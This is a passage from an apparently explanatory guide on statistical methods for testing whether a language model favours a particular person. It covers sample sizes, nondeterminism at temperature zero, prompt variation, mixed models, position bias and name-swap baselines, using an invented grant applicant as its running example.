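| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 385 |
| 75% and 70% | 5 points | 1,248 |
| 55% and 50% | 5 points | 1,562 |
| 51% and 50% | 1 point | 39,237 |

A common variant of the formula gives 388 instead of 385, so about 390 is a reasonable number to plan for when distinguishing 60% from 50%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Testing one share against a fixed 50% needs fewer answers, about 194 if the true share is 60%, but 50% is often the wrong baseline, as the effect of list order on the officer's first prompt showed.

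With only ten answers per name, a test has about a 7% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 50%. When both shares are near a half, the observed gap must be about 44 points or more to be statistically significant. So if the true difference is 10 points, any significant result will either exaggerate it more than fourfold or get its direction wrong. This is a good reason to distrust striking results from a handful of screenshots, even when they come with a p-value.

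Miller describes a way to avoid sampling noise altogether. Some developers let users see the probabilities that the model assigns to next tokens. If the model answers immediately with a name, the officer can read the probability of "Helen" directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of runs. This doesn't work for a model that reasons at length before answering, because the probability of the name then depends on that reasoning. It also doesn't help with prompt variation.

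### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero to get around the problem exaggerates a lean and also invalidates the sample-size calculation. Suppose the officer collects 100 identical answers at temperature zero. Wilson's formula gives an interval from 96% to 100%, but if every answer came from the same calculation, she has only one observation and 99 copies of it. Miller makes the equivalent point about related test questions, where a group of perfectly correlated scores counts as a single independent observation.

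Answers to the same prompt can differ even at temperature zero. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

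The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's next-token scores depend on many such additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab disagrees and attributes the differences mainly to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the software arranges the additions differently for different batch sizes. The same batch gives the same result every time, but the officer can't control how many other people are using the service when she sends her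 prompt.

The Lab's experiment supports their explanation. When they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. But the fix slows the server down. In the Lab's own test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the improved deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing this treatment can cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why deterministic operation is still used mainly for debugging and verification. Someone testing a commercial chatbot from outside shouldn't assume that deterministic mode is on.

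How much this matters for favour depends on how close the names' probabilities are. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's next-token choices when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. The choice changed at 62 of 32,640 points, and at all 62 the top token had been at most about 5% likelier than the runner-up. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. On these figures, a model that gives Marsh a 60% probability and the other applicant 40% would name her every time, but at 51–49 the name might depend on the server's workload. A stable choice would need a larger lead in bfloat16, a common but coarser number format, where the disturbances were eight times as large.

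This variation also doesn't behave like random sampling. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same statistics with batches of 16, 32 and 64, and conclude that the model switches among a small set of arithmetic paths. If Marsh wins 80 runs out of 100 at temperature zero, the 80% may reflect how often the server was busy, and a binomial interval around it has no clear meaning. A short trial can also miss the effect of batching. In the same study, batching made no difference at any size tested with texts of 512 tokens, but it did at two sizes out of three with texts of 384 tokens.

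Reasoning models are more exposed to this variation, because one changed word early on can send the rest of the reasoning in another direction. The final choice of name may then change even if the candidates were never nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The most affected was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, whose accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. The variation vanished with 32-bit numbers, which are rounded far more finely. They recommend sampling at a normal temperature, running the model many times and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit precision if only one run at temperature zero is possible. The first option is better for a claim about favour, because it measures how strongly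 the model favours the person.

The hardware effect persists under sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities themselves vary between runs, negligibly near 0 and 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. When two applicants are well matched, the probability of choosing either one falls in that range. An officer who reads the probability of "Helen" directly should therefore do so several times, at different hours.

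### Caches, updates and what to log

Some services save a reply and return it when the same question comes in again. A hundred requests could then yield one answer and 99 copies, even at a normal temperature. Long answers that match word for word may be copies, and the officer should count each stored reply only once.

Prefix caching stores the model's intermediate calculations for the opening of a prompt, rather than the finished answer, so that the server needn't repeat them. It doesn't change the sampling but can affect the arithmetic. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied requests sent one at a time, which rules out batching with other users as a cause, and found that a cached opening could lead to a different answer from a freshly processed one.

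A bigger danger is that the company changes the model without changing its name. If the officer collects Marsh's answers in the first week and the control's in the second, an update at the weekend will look like a difference between the two people. At no extra cost, she can send the requests for both names in random order over the same period, so that updates, caches and busy hours affect them alike. She also needs a log detailed enough for someone else to check whether this worked.

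| What to log | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and any version code that comes back with an answer | A product name can cover several models |
| Date, time and order of every request | An update or a busy period may coincide with one name |
| Website or programming interface, and whether search or memory was on | GPT-4o's preference for itself appeared on one and not the other |
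| System prompt and full text of the request | A single added line brought that preference back |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and length limit | They change how widely the answers vary |
| For a model on the investigator's own machines: GPUs, batch size, number format and software version | Answers at temperature zero can depend on all of these |
| Every raw answer, including refusals, errors and duplicates | Others can score the answers again |

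Public websites usually hide the system prompt, so researchers should log it as unknown when they can't see it. There is no agreed standard for such logs. This list follows from the sources of variation above.

### Testing whether free text has changed

Intervals for shares work when the outcome is a choice. But if the officer asks for a paragraph assessing each applicant, she may first want to know whether changing the name alters the paragraphs at all. Rauba and colleagues propose a permutation test for this kind of question, which she could run with 20 answers per name.

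1. Collect $k$ answers to each prompt. Here $k = 20$, so there are 40 answers altogether.
2. Use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to calculate how similar the answers are. Do this for every pair of Marsh answers (190 pairs) and for every pair made up of one Marsh answer and one control answer (400 pairs).
3. Measure the discrepancy between these two sets of similarities. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. Call the result $T_{\text{obs}}$.
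4. Shuffle the labels: split the 40 answers at random into two groups of 20, ignoring which prompt they came from, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this $B$ times.
5. Count the shuffles whose discrepancy is at least as large as $T_{\text{obs}}$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{1 + B}.$$

If the name makes no difference, the real labels are one arbitrary way of dividing the answers, and $T_{\text{obs}}$ should look like the shuffled values. Suppose 12 of 999 shuffles match or exceed it. Then $p = 13/1000 = 0.013$. Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling as one of the arrangements, so $p$ can never be zero. With 99 shuffles, it can't fall below 0.01. Shuffling takes little compute because it reuses the same 40 answers, but it can't make up for having too few answers. With three answers for each of two names, there are only 20 ways to split them, so even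 the most extreme arrangement has a p-value of about 0.05.

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the pooled answers is equally probable if the null hypothesis is true. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this assumption. It fails if the model is updated between the two sets of answers, and a significant result may then reflect the update rather than the name. Sending the requests in random order protects against this error.

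What the investigator shuffles also matters. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) described an earlier version of the method, which assumed that the similarity scores were exchangeable. They aren't, because each answer contributes to many scores, and one odd answer shifts all of those scores. The 2025 version shuffles the answers themselves, so it is the better one to use.

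A paragraph about Helen Marsh contains her name and a paragraph about the control contains a different one, so their embeddings could differ even if everything else matched. The officer should therefore mask the texts before step 2, as she would before scoring their tone.

Even then, a small p-value shows only that the answers changed in meaning. The test would reject the null hypothesis whether the model praised Marsh's leadership and the control's originality equally warmly or was harsher about Marsh. In one of the paper's examples, telling GPT-4 to act as a comedian significantly changed its answers to a healthcare question, with a discrepancy of 0.32. The discrepancy doesn't measure quality or favour, and it can be well above zero even when the change isn't significant, as it was when telling GPT-4 to act as a doctor gave 0.22.

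A large p-value does not prove that the answers are the same. Rauba and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and changed the model. A study could use the same approach to look for an unannounced model update, by comparing answers from its first and last days. But when they compared other models with GPT-4, only two gave significantly different responses at the sample size they used. Because the test can miss the replacement of one model by another, it could easily miss an update.

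To find out who was treated better, the officer can keep the shuffling and replace the similarities with a signed outcome, such as Marsh's average warmth score minus the control's. The same approach works for choices. Suppose the model picked Marsh over Tubb five times out of five, and picked a control over Tubb three times out of five. There are 252 ways to divide those ten answers into two groups of five, and 112 of them produce a gap at least as large in either direction. The two-sided p-value is 112/252, or 0.44, so chance could easily produce the 40-point lead.

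## Wording and order of the options

Repeating a prompt measures only how the model answers that exact wording. With 1,000 answers for each name, the officer could be confident of Marsh's ten-point lead over a control on the grant prompt, but she would not know whether Marsh also leads when the same question is phrased differently or when the task is different, such as choosing a laboratory head.

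A claim that a model consistently favours someone covers prompts that nobody has tried as well as those that were tested. But a foundation that puts every application through one fixed prompt should test only that prompt.

### Prompts as a sample

In 1973 the psychologist Clark named this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy and illustrated it with a thought experiment by Coleman. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells it. Two experimenters disagree about whether people do better with nouns or with verbs, though there is actually no difference. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests them on many people. Some words are easier than others, and by chance one experimenter gets easy nouns and the other easy verbs. With enough participants, both get statistically significant results in opposite directions, which hold for the words they tested but not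 for nouns and verbs in general.

The same can happen when prompts replace words and repeated answers replace participants. Two investigators, each using a single prompt, could collect enough answers to rule out sampling noise, and one could still find that the model favours Marsh while the other finds that it disfavours her.

Small changes of wording can have large effects. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in a list, with 500 trials per condition. The model was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before a list of 20 items, and 76.2% of the time when it came after. Each figure has a margin of sampling error of about four points. The experiment used an old model and measured accuracy rather than favour, but most people would have considered the two wordings equivalent. Ball and colleagues conclude that intuitions based on humans are an unreliable guide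 to which changes "make no difference" to a model.

The remedy is to treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger population, as a survey treats its respondents. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, argued for this approach in experiments that use photographs of a few people to represent a whole ethnic group. Forster and Dickinson simulated language experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that the usual tests, which ignore this problem, could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases.

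### How many prompts, and how many answers to each

Let $D_q$ be the target's true advantage on prompt $q$. Across the population of prompts it has mean $\Delta$, the quantity we want, and standard deviation $\tau$. With $R$ answers to the prompt, the investigator observes

$$d_q = D_q + e_q,$$

where $e_q$ is sampling noise with variance $\sigma^2/R$. The noise is independent of the prompt's true advantage, so the variance of $d_q$ is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/R$. Averaging over $P$ independently drawn prompts divides this by $P$:

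$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\tau^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2}{PR}.$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.15 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no answer when the chance of a yes is near one half. The officer can collect 10,000 answers. The last column below gives the chance that a test at the 5% level that takes no account of the prompts would indicate favour or disfavour when the true average advantage is zero.

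| Design | Correct standard error | Standard error ignoring prompts | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 10,000 answers | 0.150 | 0.005 | 95% |
| 10 prompts, 1,000 answers each | 0.048 | 0.005 | 84% |
| 200 prompts, 50 answers each | 0.012 | 0.005 | 40% |

If the officer compares two shares, with $R$ answers for each name, $\sigma^2$ roughly doubles. The correct standard errors for the last two designs are then 0.048 and 0.013, so the change hardly matters.

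The term $\tau^2/P$ doesn't contain $R$, so with ten prompts the standard error can't fall below $0.15/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.047, however many answers the officer collects. Miller advises repeating each question only until $\sigma^2/R$ is small compared with $\tau^2$. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Asking each question four times instead of once then halves the variance, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

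One answer to each of 10,000 prompts would be more precise still, but somebody has to write the prompts. If a new prompt costs as much as $c$ extra answers, the most precise design for a given budget uses about

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{c}$$

answers per prompt. With the numbers above and $c = 100$, that is 33.

The officer won't know $\tau$ and $\sigma$ beforehand, and she can't safely borrow them from a study with a different outcome. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 answers to each. The version of the prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and random differences between answers to the same prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas in the same answers, the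 figures were 4% and 34%. A warmth score for descriptions of Marsh could likewise need many more or far fewer prompts than a count of how often the model picks her, and a small pilot study would show which.

### Putting numbers on "consistently"

Besides the average advantage, three figures describe how consistent the favour is: the share of prompts on which the target leads, the standard deviation $\tau$ of the advantage between prompts, and a 95% prediction interval for the advantage on a new prompt from the same population. If the advantages roughly follow a bell curve, the prediction interval is

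$$\hat\Delta \pm t_{P-1}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE^2},$$

where $t_{P-1}$ is close to 1.96 for a large number of prompts and 2.26 for ten.

Two invented models each give Marsh an average advantage of 6 points. The officer tests both on 200 prompts, with 50 answers per name on each prompt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Variation between prompts ($\tau$) | 0.15 | 0.03 |
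| 95% confidence interval for the average | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new prompt | −0.24 to 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Share of prompts on which Marsh truly leads | 66% | 98% |

Both models favour Marsh on average, but only model B does so consistently. With model A, a new prompt has about a one in three chance of putting Marsh at a disadvantage.

Counting the prompts on which Marsh comes out ahead won't reveal this difference reliably. With 50 answers per name, sampling noise adds a standard deviation of about 0.10 to each prompt's observed advantage. Marsh would then appear to lead on about 63% of prompts with model A and 72% with model B, although the true figures are 66% and 98%. To estimate $\tau$, the officer has to subtract the noise from the observed variance $s_d^2$ of the prompt-level differences:

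$$\hat\tau^2 = s_d^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{R}.$$

With 500 answers per name, Marsh would appear to lead on about 92% of prompts with model B. So estimating the average advantage requires many prompts, while counting the prompts on which Marsh leads also requires many answers to each one. There is no established cut-off for "consistently", but a strict rule would reserve the word for cases where the whole prediction interval is above zero. Model B falls just short of that, and with model A the average advantage would have to be about 30 points to meet it.

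### Clustered standard errors and mixed models

The simplest correct analysis reduces each prompt to one number, the target's share minus the controls' average share, and treats those $P$ numbers as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{P}$, which already includes the sampling noise.

Clustered standard errors give nearly the same result when every prompt has the same number of answers, and they also work when the numbers differ. A cluster is a group of scores that may be related, here all those from one prompt. For an average of $n$ scores, Miller's formula comes to almost exactly

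$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c T_c^2}.$$

$T_c$ is the sum of the differences between each score in cluster $c$ and the overall mean. If the scores from one prompt tend to be all high or all low, these differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On a real evaluation that puts the same mathematics problems in many languages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.62 percentage points, compared with an ordinary one of 0.86. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

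Like those translations, paraphrases of the same task will probably produce similar results. If the officer writes ten wordings for each of 20 tasks, she should cluster her standard errors by task, which gives her 20 independent units instead of 200. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a finite-sample correction to the clustered errors when there are so few units.

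A mixed model estimates the average favour and its variation together. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines a mathematics benchmark, describes how language researchers adopted such models in response to Clark's argument. For a yes-or-no outcome, with one control, it could be

$$\log\frac{p_{q}(x)}{1-p_{q}(x)} = \alpha + a_q + (\beta + b_q)\,x,$$

where $x$ is 1 for the target and 0 for the control, and $p_q(x)$ is the chance of being chosen on prompt $q$. The term $a_q$ raises or lowers the chance for both names on that prompt, $\beta$ is the target's average advantage in log-odds, and $b_q$ is the extra advantage or disadvantage on that prompt. The standard deviation of $b_q$ plays the role of $\tau$.

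Software often includes $a_q$ by default but leaves out $b_q$. Leaving out $b_q$ means assuming that the target's advantage is the same on every prompt, which is part of what the officer wants to test. In the design with ten prompts and 1,000 answers per name, it would give a standard error of about 0.007 instead of 0.048 on the probability scale. *A validity-guided workflow* advises adding terms like $b_q$ when a condition varies within prompts, unless the software can't fit them.

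*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how large the $a_q$ part can be. In July 2026, four models with web search each answered 120 questions, such as "Who's the best real estate agent in Warsaw?", five times. Of the 2,400 answers, 25.8% named at least one individual professional. After adjustment for country, trade, model and question language, the prompts' log-odds of producing a name still varied with a standard deviation of 1.30. If a typical prompt has a 25% chance of producing a name, a prompt one standard deviation higher has a 55% chance, and one a standard deviation lower has an 8% chance.

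Answers to the same prompt were so alike that the 2,400 answers provided about as much information on the overall rate as 407 independent ones. Correcting for this changed some conclusions. On nine questions asked both in English and in a local language, the models named someone in 36.7% of the English answers and 15.6% of the local-language answers. The p-value for this difference was 0.000007 when the test treated all 360 answers as independent and 0.074 when it accounted for clustering.

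Żatuchin has a disclosed commercial interest in a company that sells this kind of measurement. The study measures whether the model names anyone, not whom it names, so it doesn't measure favour. When a name swap uses the same prompt for the target and the control, any effect the prompt has equally on both cancels out. The 1.30 is therefore a reason not to compare Marsh on one set of prompts with a control on another.

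Fitting a mixed model doesn't guarantee a correct interval. Żatuchin's model puts the odds of naming someone 1.29 times as high in Poland as in the Baltics, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.57. But the study had only 30 Polish prompts and 39 Baltic ones. With a prompt standard deviation of 1.30, the standard error of the difference has to be at least

$$1.30\sqrt{\frac{1}{30}+\frac{1}{39}} \approx 0.32$$

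in log-odds, which stretches the interval to roughly 0.7 to 2.4. The likely culprit is the fitting method, a fast approximation that often understates uncertainty. The paper's separate clustered comparison found no clear difference between the two markets. Anyone who reports a mixed model can do the same check by hand.

### When the first option wins

The order of the names is part of the prompt too, and its effect can look exactly like favour. Suppose a model picks whoever comes first 80% of the time, regardless of who that is, and Marsh comes first in 75% of the trials. Her win rate is

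$$0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.65.$$

Over 1,000 trials, a test against an even chance would give a p-value far below one in a billion. An imbalance like this can arise unintentionally. For example, if the foundation's software lists applicants alphabetically, Marsh always comes before Tubb.

Bhetwal and colleagues measured this position bias in their study of first names. In each round, they drew two names from lists of the 500 most popular in the 1980s or the 2010s, alternating between pairs that differed in decade and pairs that differed in gender. The model then chose which name fitted each of 30 sentences, such as one about a 20th high school reunion, with the names in random order every time. Each model completed 2,000 rounds, giving 60,000 answers. The researchers used a mixed model to separate the effect of being listed first from the effects of gender, age, popularity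 and race.

| Model | Odds of choosing the first name | As a probability | Factor by which gender shifts the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 22.1 | 96% | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.5 | 91% | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.8 | 83% | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.3 | 77% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | 71% | 1.3 |

In every model, position mattered more than the gender of the name. The models were small and fairly old, and the paper is inconsistent about which ones it tested, listing smaller versions of Llama and Gemma in its method than in its results. All 300,000 answers came from a single prompt format, which the researchers kept fixed to avoid confounding. The odds might be quite different with another question layout.

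Larger models show a weaker effect. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a Manhattan Institute report, had 20 models choose between two people for a promotion, a loan, a university place and nine other benefits. Over 23,983 decisions, the models chose the person listed first 57.2% of the time. They chose women over men 56.4% of the time, so position mattered about as much as gender. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the man's and woman's names swapped but the documents in the same order. If the better document came first, choosing it would therefore count towards the order effect both times. This should mostly even out over hundreds of pairs, but it makes the 57.2% figure less certain than the number of decisions suggests.

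The order effect was much weaker or absent when models chose whom to lay off, evict or blame. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that the effect also depends on the quality of the options. Models tended to favour the first of two good candidates but the second of two poor ones, and among three they favoured the middle one. So the officer can't measure position bias on one set of applicants and subtract it from her results for another.

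### Balancing the order

Full balancing avoids the need to subtract anything. The officer runs every prompt in both orders, equally often, for Marsh and for each control. If the model chooses the first option with probability $b$ and the target comes first in a fraction $f$ of trials, a target who gets no favour wins

$$w = fb + (1-f)(1-b)$$

of the time. When $f$ is one half, $w$ is one half whatever the value of $b$.

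Rozado recommends averaging over repeated runs in random order. This also removes the bias on average, but exact balance is more precise. With $b = 0.8$ and 100 trials of one prompt, the standard error is 5 points with random order and 4 with exact balance. The number of possible orders rises from six for three names to 120 for five, so with longer lists the officer can rotate the names until each has been in every position equally often, or draw the orders at random.

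Existing data with unequal orders may still be usable if the log records who was listed first. The officer can calculate Marsh's share when listed first and her share when listed second, then average the two with equal weight. In the example above, the shares are 80% and 20%, so the apparent 65% win rate becomes 50%. She should publish both shares as well as their average, because a person who wins 60% of the time in either position has the same average as one who wins 99% when first and 21% when second, even though order strongly affects only the latter's result.

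A strong position bias can hide real favour even when the order of the names is balanced. Phi-3.5 Mini's odds of choosing the first name were 22 to 1. If such a model also doubled the odds for Marsh, she would win about 98% of the time when listed first and 8% when listed second, an average of 53%. With no position bias, the same doubling would give her 67%. The average is lower in the biased model because almost every answer depends on position, so Marsh's identity rarely changes the result. Analysing the results in log-odds, with a term for position, recovers the factor of two. Asking for a separate rating of each applicant might avoid the problem.

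Labels and punctuation need the same care. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. Changing the option labels from lowercase to capital letters raised accuracy by 6 points, and putting double brackets around them lowered it by 6. If the first applicant is always "A" and the second "B", swapping the names balances position and label together. If the labels are assigned independently of position, the officer has to balance each one.

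### Writing the prompts before the test

There are no established rules for choosing prompts in a test of favour, but most of the precautions follow from the errors above. The investigator should first describe the population of prompts in a sentence, such as "requests in which a foundation's staff compare two applicants for money, posts or honours". The best sample is a random draw from real requests. An investigator without access to real requests can follow Żatuchin, who fixed in advance 120 questions that a buyer would plausibly type and published them all.

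For a fixed number of prompts, more tasks are usually better than more wordings of each task. With 200 prompts, forty tasks with five wordings each will usually provide more information about the population than five tasks with forty wordings each. The set should include some tasks where being chosen is bad, such as deciding whose grant to cut. These help distinguish a model that favours Marsh from one that simply produces her name more readily, because only the second would choose her for them.

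Haase and colleagues offer a useful range of small changes to the wording: rephrasing a sentence, altering the format, moving the information around and adding typing errors. Each template should have a blank for the name, so that every person gets the same text. Ideally the writer doesn't know who the target is, because someone who knows it is a famous entrepreneur may write "Who is the bolder leader?" without noticing that "bolder" suits the target. A second person should check that the paraphrases of a task still require the same decision. Another language model can draft the paraphrases, but they need the same check and may all resemble one another.

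The investigator can first test the prompts on control names alone. This will identify questions that the model always refuses and give a first estimate of the noise, without revealing the target's results. Before sending the first request with the target's name, the investigator should publish a dated file that lists the prompts, the number of answers to collect and the rules for excluding a prompt.

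Hand-written prompts are never a random sample, so the standard error covers only prompts like the ones their writer would produce. Separately testing a second set written by someone else would show whether the result depends on the writer.

Fixing the prompts in advance matters because it is easy to justify dropping a few afterwards. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.15, as before, and the model has no average preference for or against Marsh. An investigator who writes 20 prompts, discards ten as "unclear" and keeps the ten on which Marsh did best will find an average advantage of nearly 12 points, even with unlimited answers to each prompt.

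## Name-swap tests and the ordinary spread between names

A name-swap test changes only the name in a fixed set of prompts. The design comes from labour economics. In a field experiment reported in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that fictitious résumés with White-sounding names drew more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes how researchers applied this design to language models, and cautions that a name rarely signals only one attribute. Those studies compare groups of names. Testing a claim about one person uses the same procedure but a different final comparison.

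### Running the swap

1. Write each prompt with a blank for the name, and settle everything else, including the rival's name and record.
2. Fill the blank with the target's name and then with each control name. Every name gets the same prompts, the same number of answers to each, and both orders equally often.
3. Send all the requests in random order over the same period.
4. For each prompt $q$, calculate the share of answers that choose each name. Call it $\bar{Y}_{t,q}$ for the target and $\bar{Y}_{c,q}$ for control $c$.
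5. Subtract within each prompt, then average over the $P$ prompts:

$$\hat\Delta_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{q=1}^{P}\left(\bar{Y}_{t,q} - \bar{Y}_{c,q}\right).$$

Pairing by prompt removes a lot of variation. Marsh's chance of being chosen varied by 30 points across the officer's four original tasks, but her lead over the controls varied by only 12.

Pairing also makes small, steady differences easier to detect, but the paired version of Cohen's $d$, called $d_z$, can exaggerate them just as $d$ does. It divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. *Plausible but Not Valid* points out that $d_z$ is therefore large when a model shifts everyone by the same small amount. If Marsh's lead averaged about one point across prompts, with a standard deviation of half a point, her $d_z$ would be about 2, although the lead would change only one decision in a hundred.

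### When the name contradicts the content

Helen Marsh is an invented person, so her name fits any record. A famous name is associated with facts that can conflict with the record. If the officer puts a Nobel laureate's name on an application from someone who finished a doctorate last year, the model might treat the applicant as a namesake, point out a mistake, or answer from its training data about the laureate. Any of these could change the outcome, and an unknown control name would trigger none of them.

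In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 real politicians into 450 sentences from European news articles. They asked seven models, all now old, whether each sentence was negative, neutral or positive about the person named. They first removed sentences that fitted only one politician, such as one that called Christine Lagarde the director of the International Monetary Fund and one about Angela Merkel negotiating a coalition with Germany's Social Democrats. They also wrote a male and a female version of every sentence they kept.

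Their filter was too loose for a claim about one person. They accepted a sentence in which someone "recommended that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties", with Mussolini's name as the one to replace. Replacing it with Jacinda Ardern, who was born in 1980, makes the sentence absurd, and using Hitler, who was also on the list, makes it about his ties with himself. A few such sentences will hardly affect an average over hundreds of politicians, but they could noticeably change the result for one. The officer should read every prompt with the target's name filled in, and drop the unsuitable ones for all names before she sees any outcomes.

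The sentence task is well suited to testing real people because the correct label depends on the sentence, so a politician's actual merit shouldn't affect it. But when the model is asked who was the better prime minister, changing the name also changes the record being judged. The officer could avoid this by attributing the same new piece of work, such as a budget proposal, to different people, because its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it.

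Alternatively, a researcher could have experts score the real records with the names removed, then compare the model's scores with theirs. Suppose the experts give the target 8.0 out of 10 and the controls an average of 7.0, while the model gives them 8.4 and 7.1. The model exceeds the experts by 0.4 for the target and 0.1 for the controls, which leaves 0.3 points of possible favour. This comparison requires the experts and the model to use the scale in the same way. It also inherits any bias the experts have, and they may recognise a famous person from the record alone.

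### Why two names are not enough

A language model almost certainly treats any two names differently, even when nobody suspects it of favouring either one. Rejecting the null hypothesis that it treats them identically in a name-swap test is therefore little evidence of favouritism.

Elbouanani and colleagues also ran their test with invented names, one for each politician, matched on gender, birth year and country. They tested each name in 450 sentences across 42 combinations of model and language. Even after this much averaging, the invented names' scores differed. On a scale from −1 to 1, Talita Ribeiro scored highest at +0.036, and János Sárközi and Vladimir Antonov scored lowest at −0.057.

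The spread matters more as the number of answers grows. Suppose the true shares of comparable control names vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. If the officer picks two of these names at random and tests whether the model treats them the same, her chance of finding a "significant" difference is as follows.

| Answers per name | Chance of p < 0.05 between two ordinary names |
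|---|---|
| 100 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 87% |

The model really does treat the two names differently, so these aren't false positives in the usual sense, but the difference is no evidence that either person is special. Collecting more answers makes the problem worse.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument. They call any edit to a prompt a compound treatment, meaning that it combines the attribute of interest with incidental changes to the text. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers on 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answers on 14.1%. The first test alone might have suggested that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

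A reanalysis of a published dataset of 100 medical cases used two Llama 3.1 models. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than sampling noise would. Twelve of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with the effects of paraphrases that altered a similar share of the text. A study that allows only for sampling noise can therefore mistake a model's general sensitivity to changes in wording for an effect of the specific edit.

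The datasets were small, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make the comparison too strict. But the method can detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues changed biographies of professors and nurses from male to female, Qwen3-32B's log-odds of choosing "professor" fell by about half a unit, a much larger change than paraphrasing produced.

Some harmless edits have little effect on a model's output. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) used "standing" as a placebo in place of "White" or "Black" in the prompt. Across five models, "Black" shifted the average selection score by 0.102 and "White" by 0.025, while "standing" shifted it by −0.008. Differences between whole groups of names can also be tiny. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, found no significant contrast among 36 and measured a callback gap of −0.2 percentage points,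 with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. But individual names can vary considerably even when the average gap is near zero, and one placebo word can't show how much a typical edit matters.

The amount of text changed matters too. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens altered by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. The natural baseline for a name swap is therefore another name swap. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, included this as a separate condition, replacing a patient's name with another from the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", in 9,346 cases.

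By extending that condition to many names, the investigator can measure the between-name spread, which is how much the outcome differs among control names that nobody suspects of being favoured. The null hypothesis then becomes that the target is one more draw from the same population as the controls, and the investigator tests whether the target falls outside their ordinary range.

### Testing one person against the spread

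Suppose the target wins 62% of 1,000 answers. The officer runs 20 controls through the same prompts, also with 1,000 answers each, and gets these percentages:

39, 41, 43, 44, 45, 46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56, 57, 59, 61.

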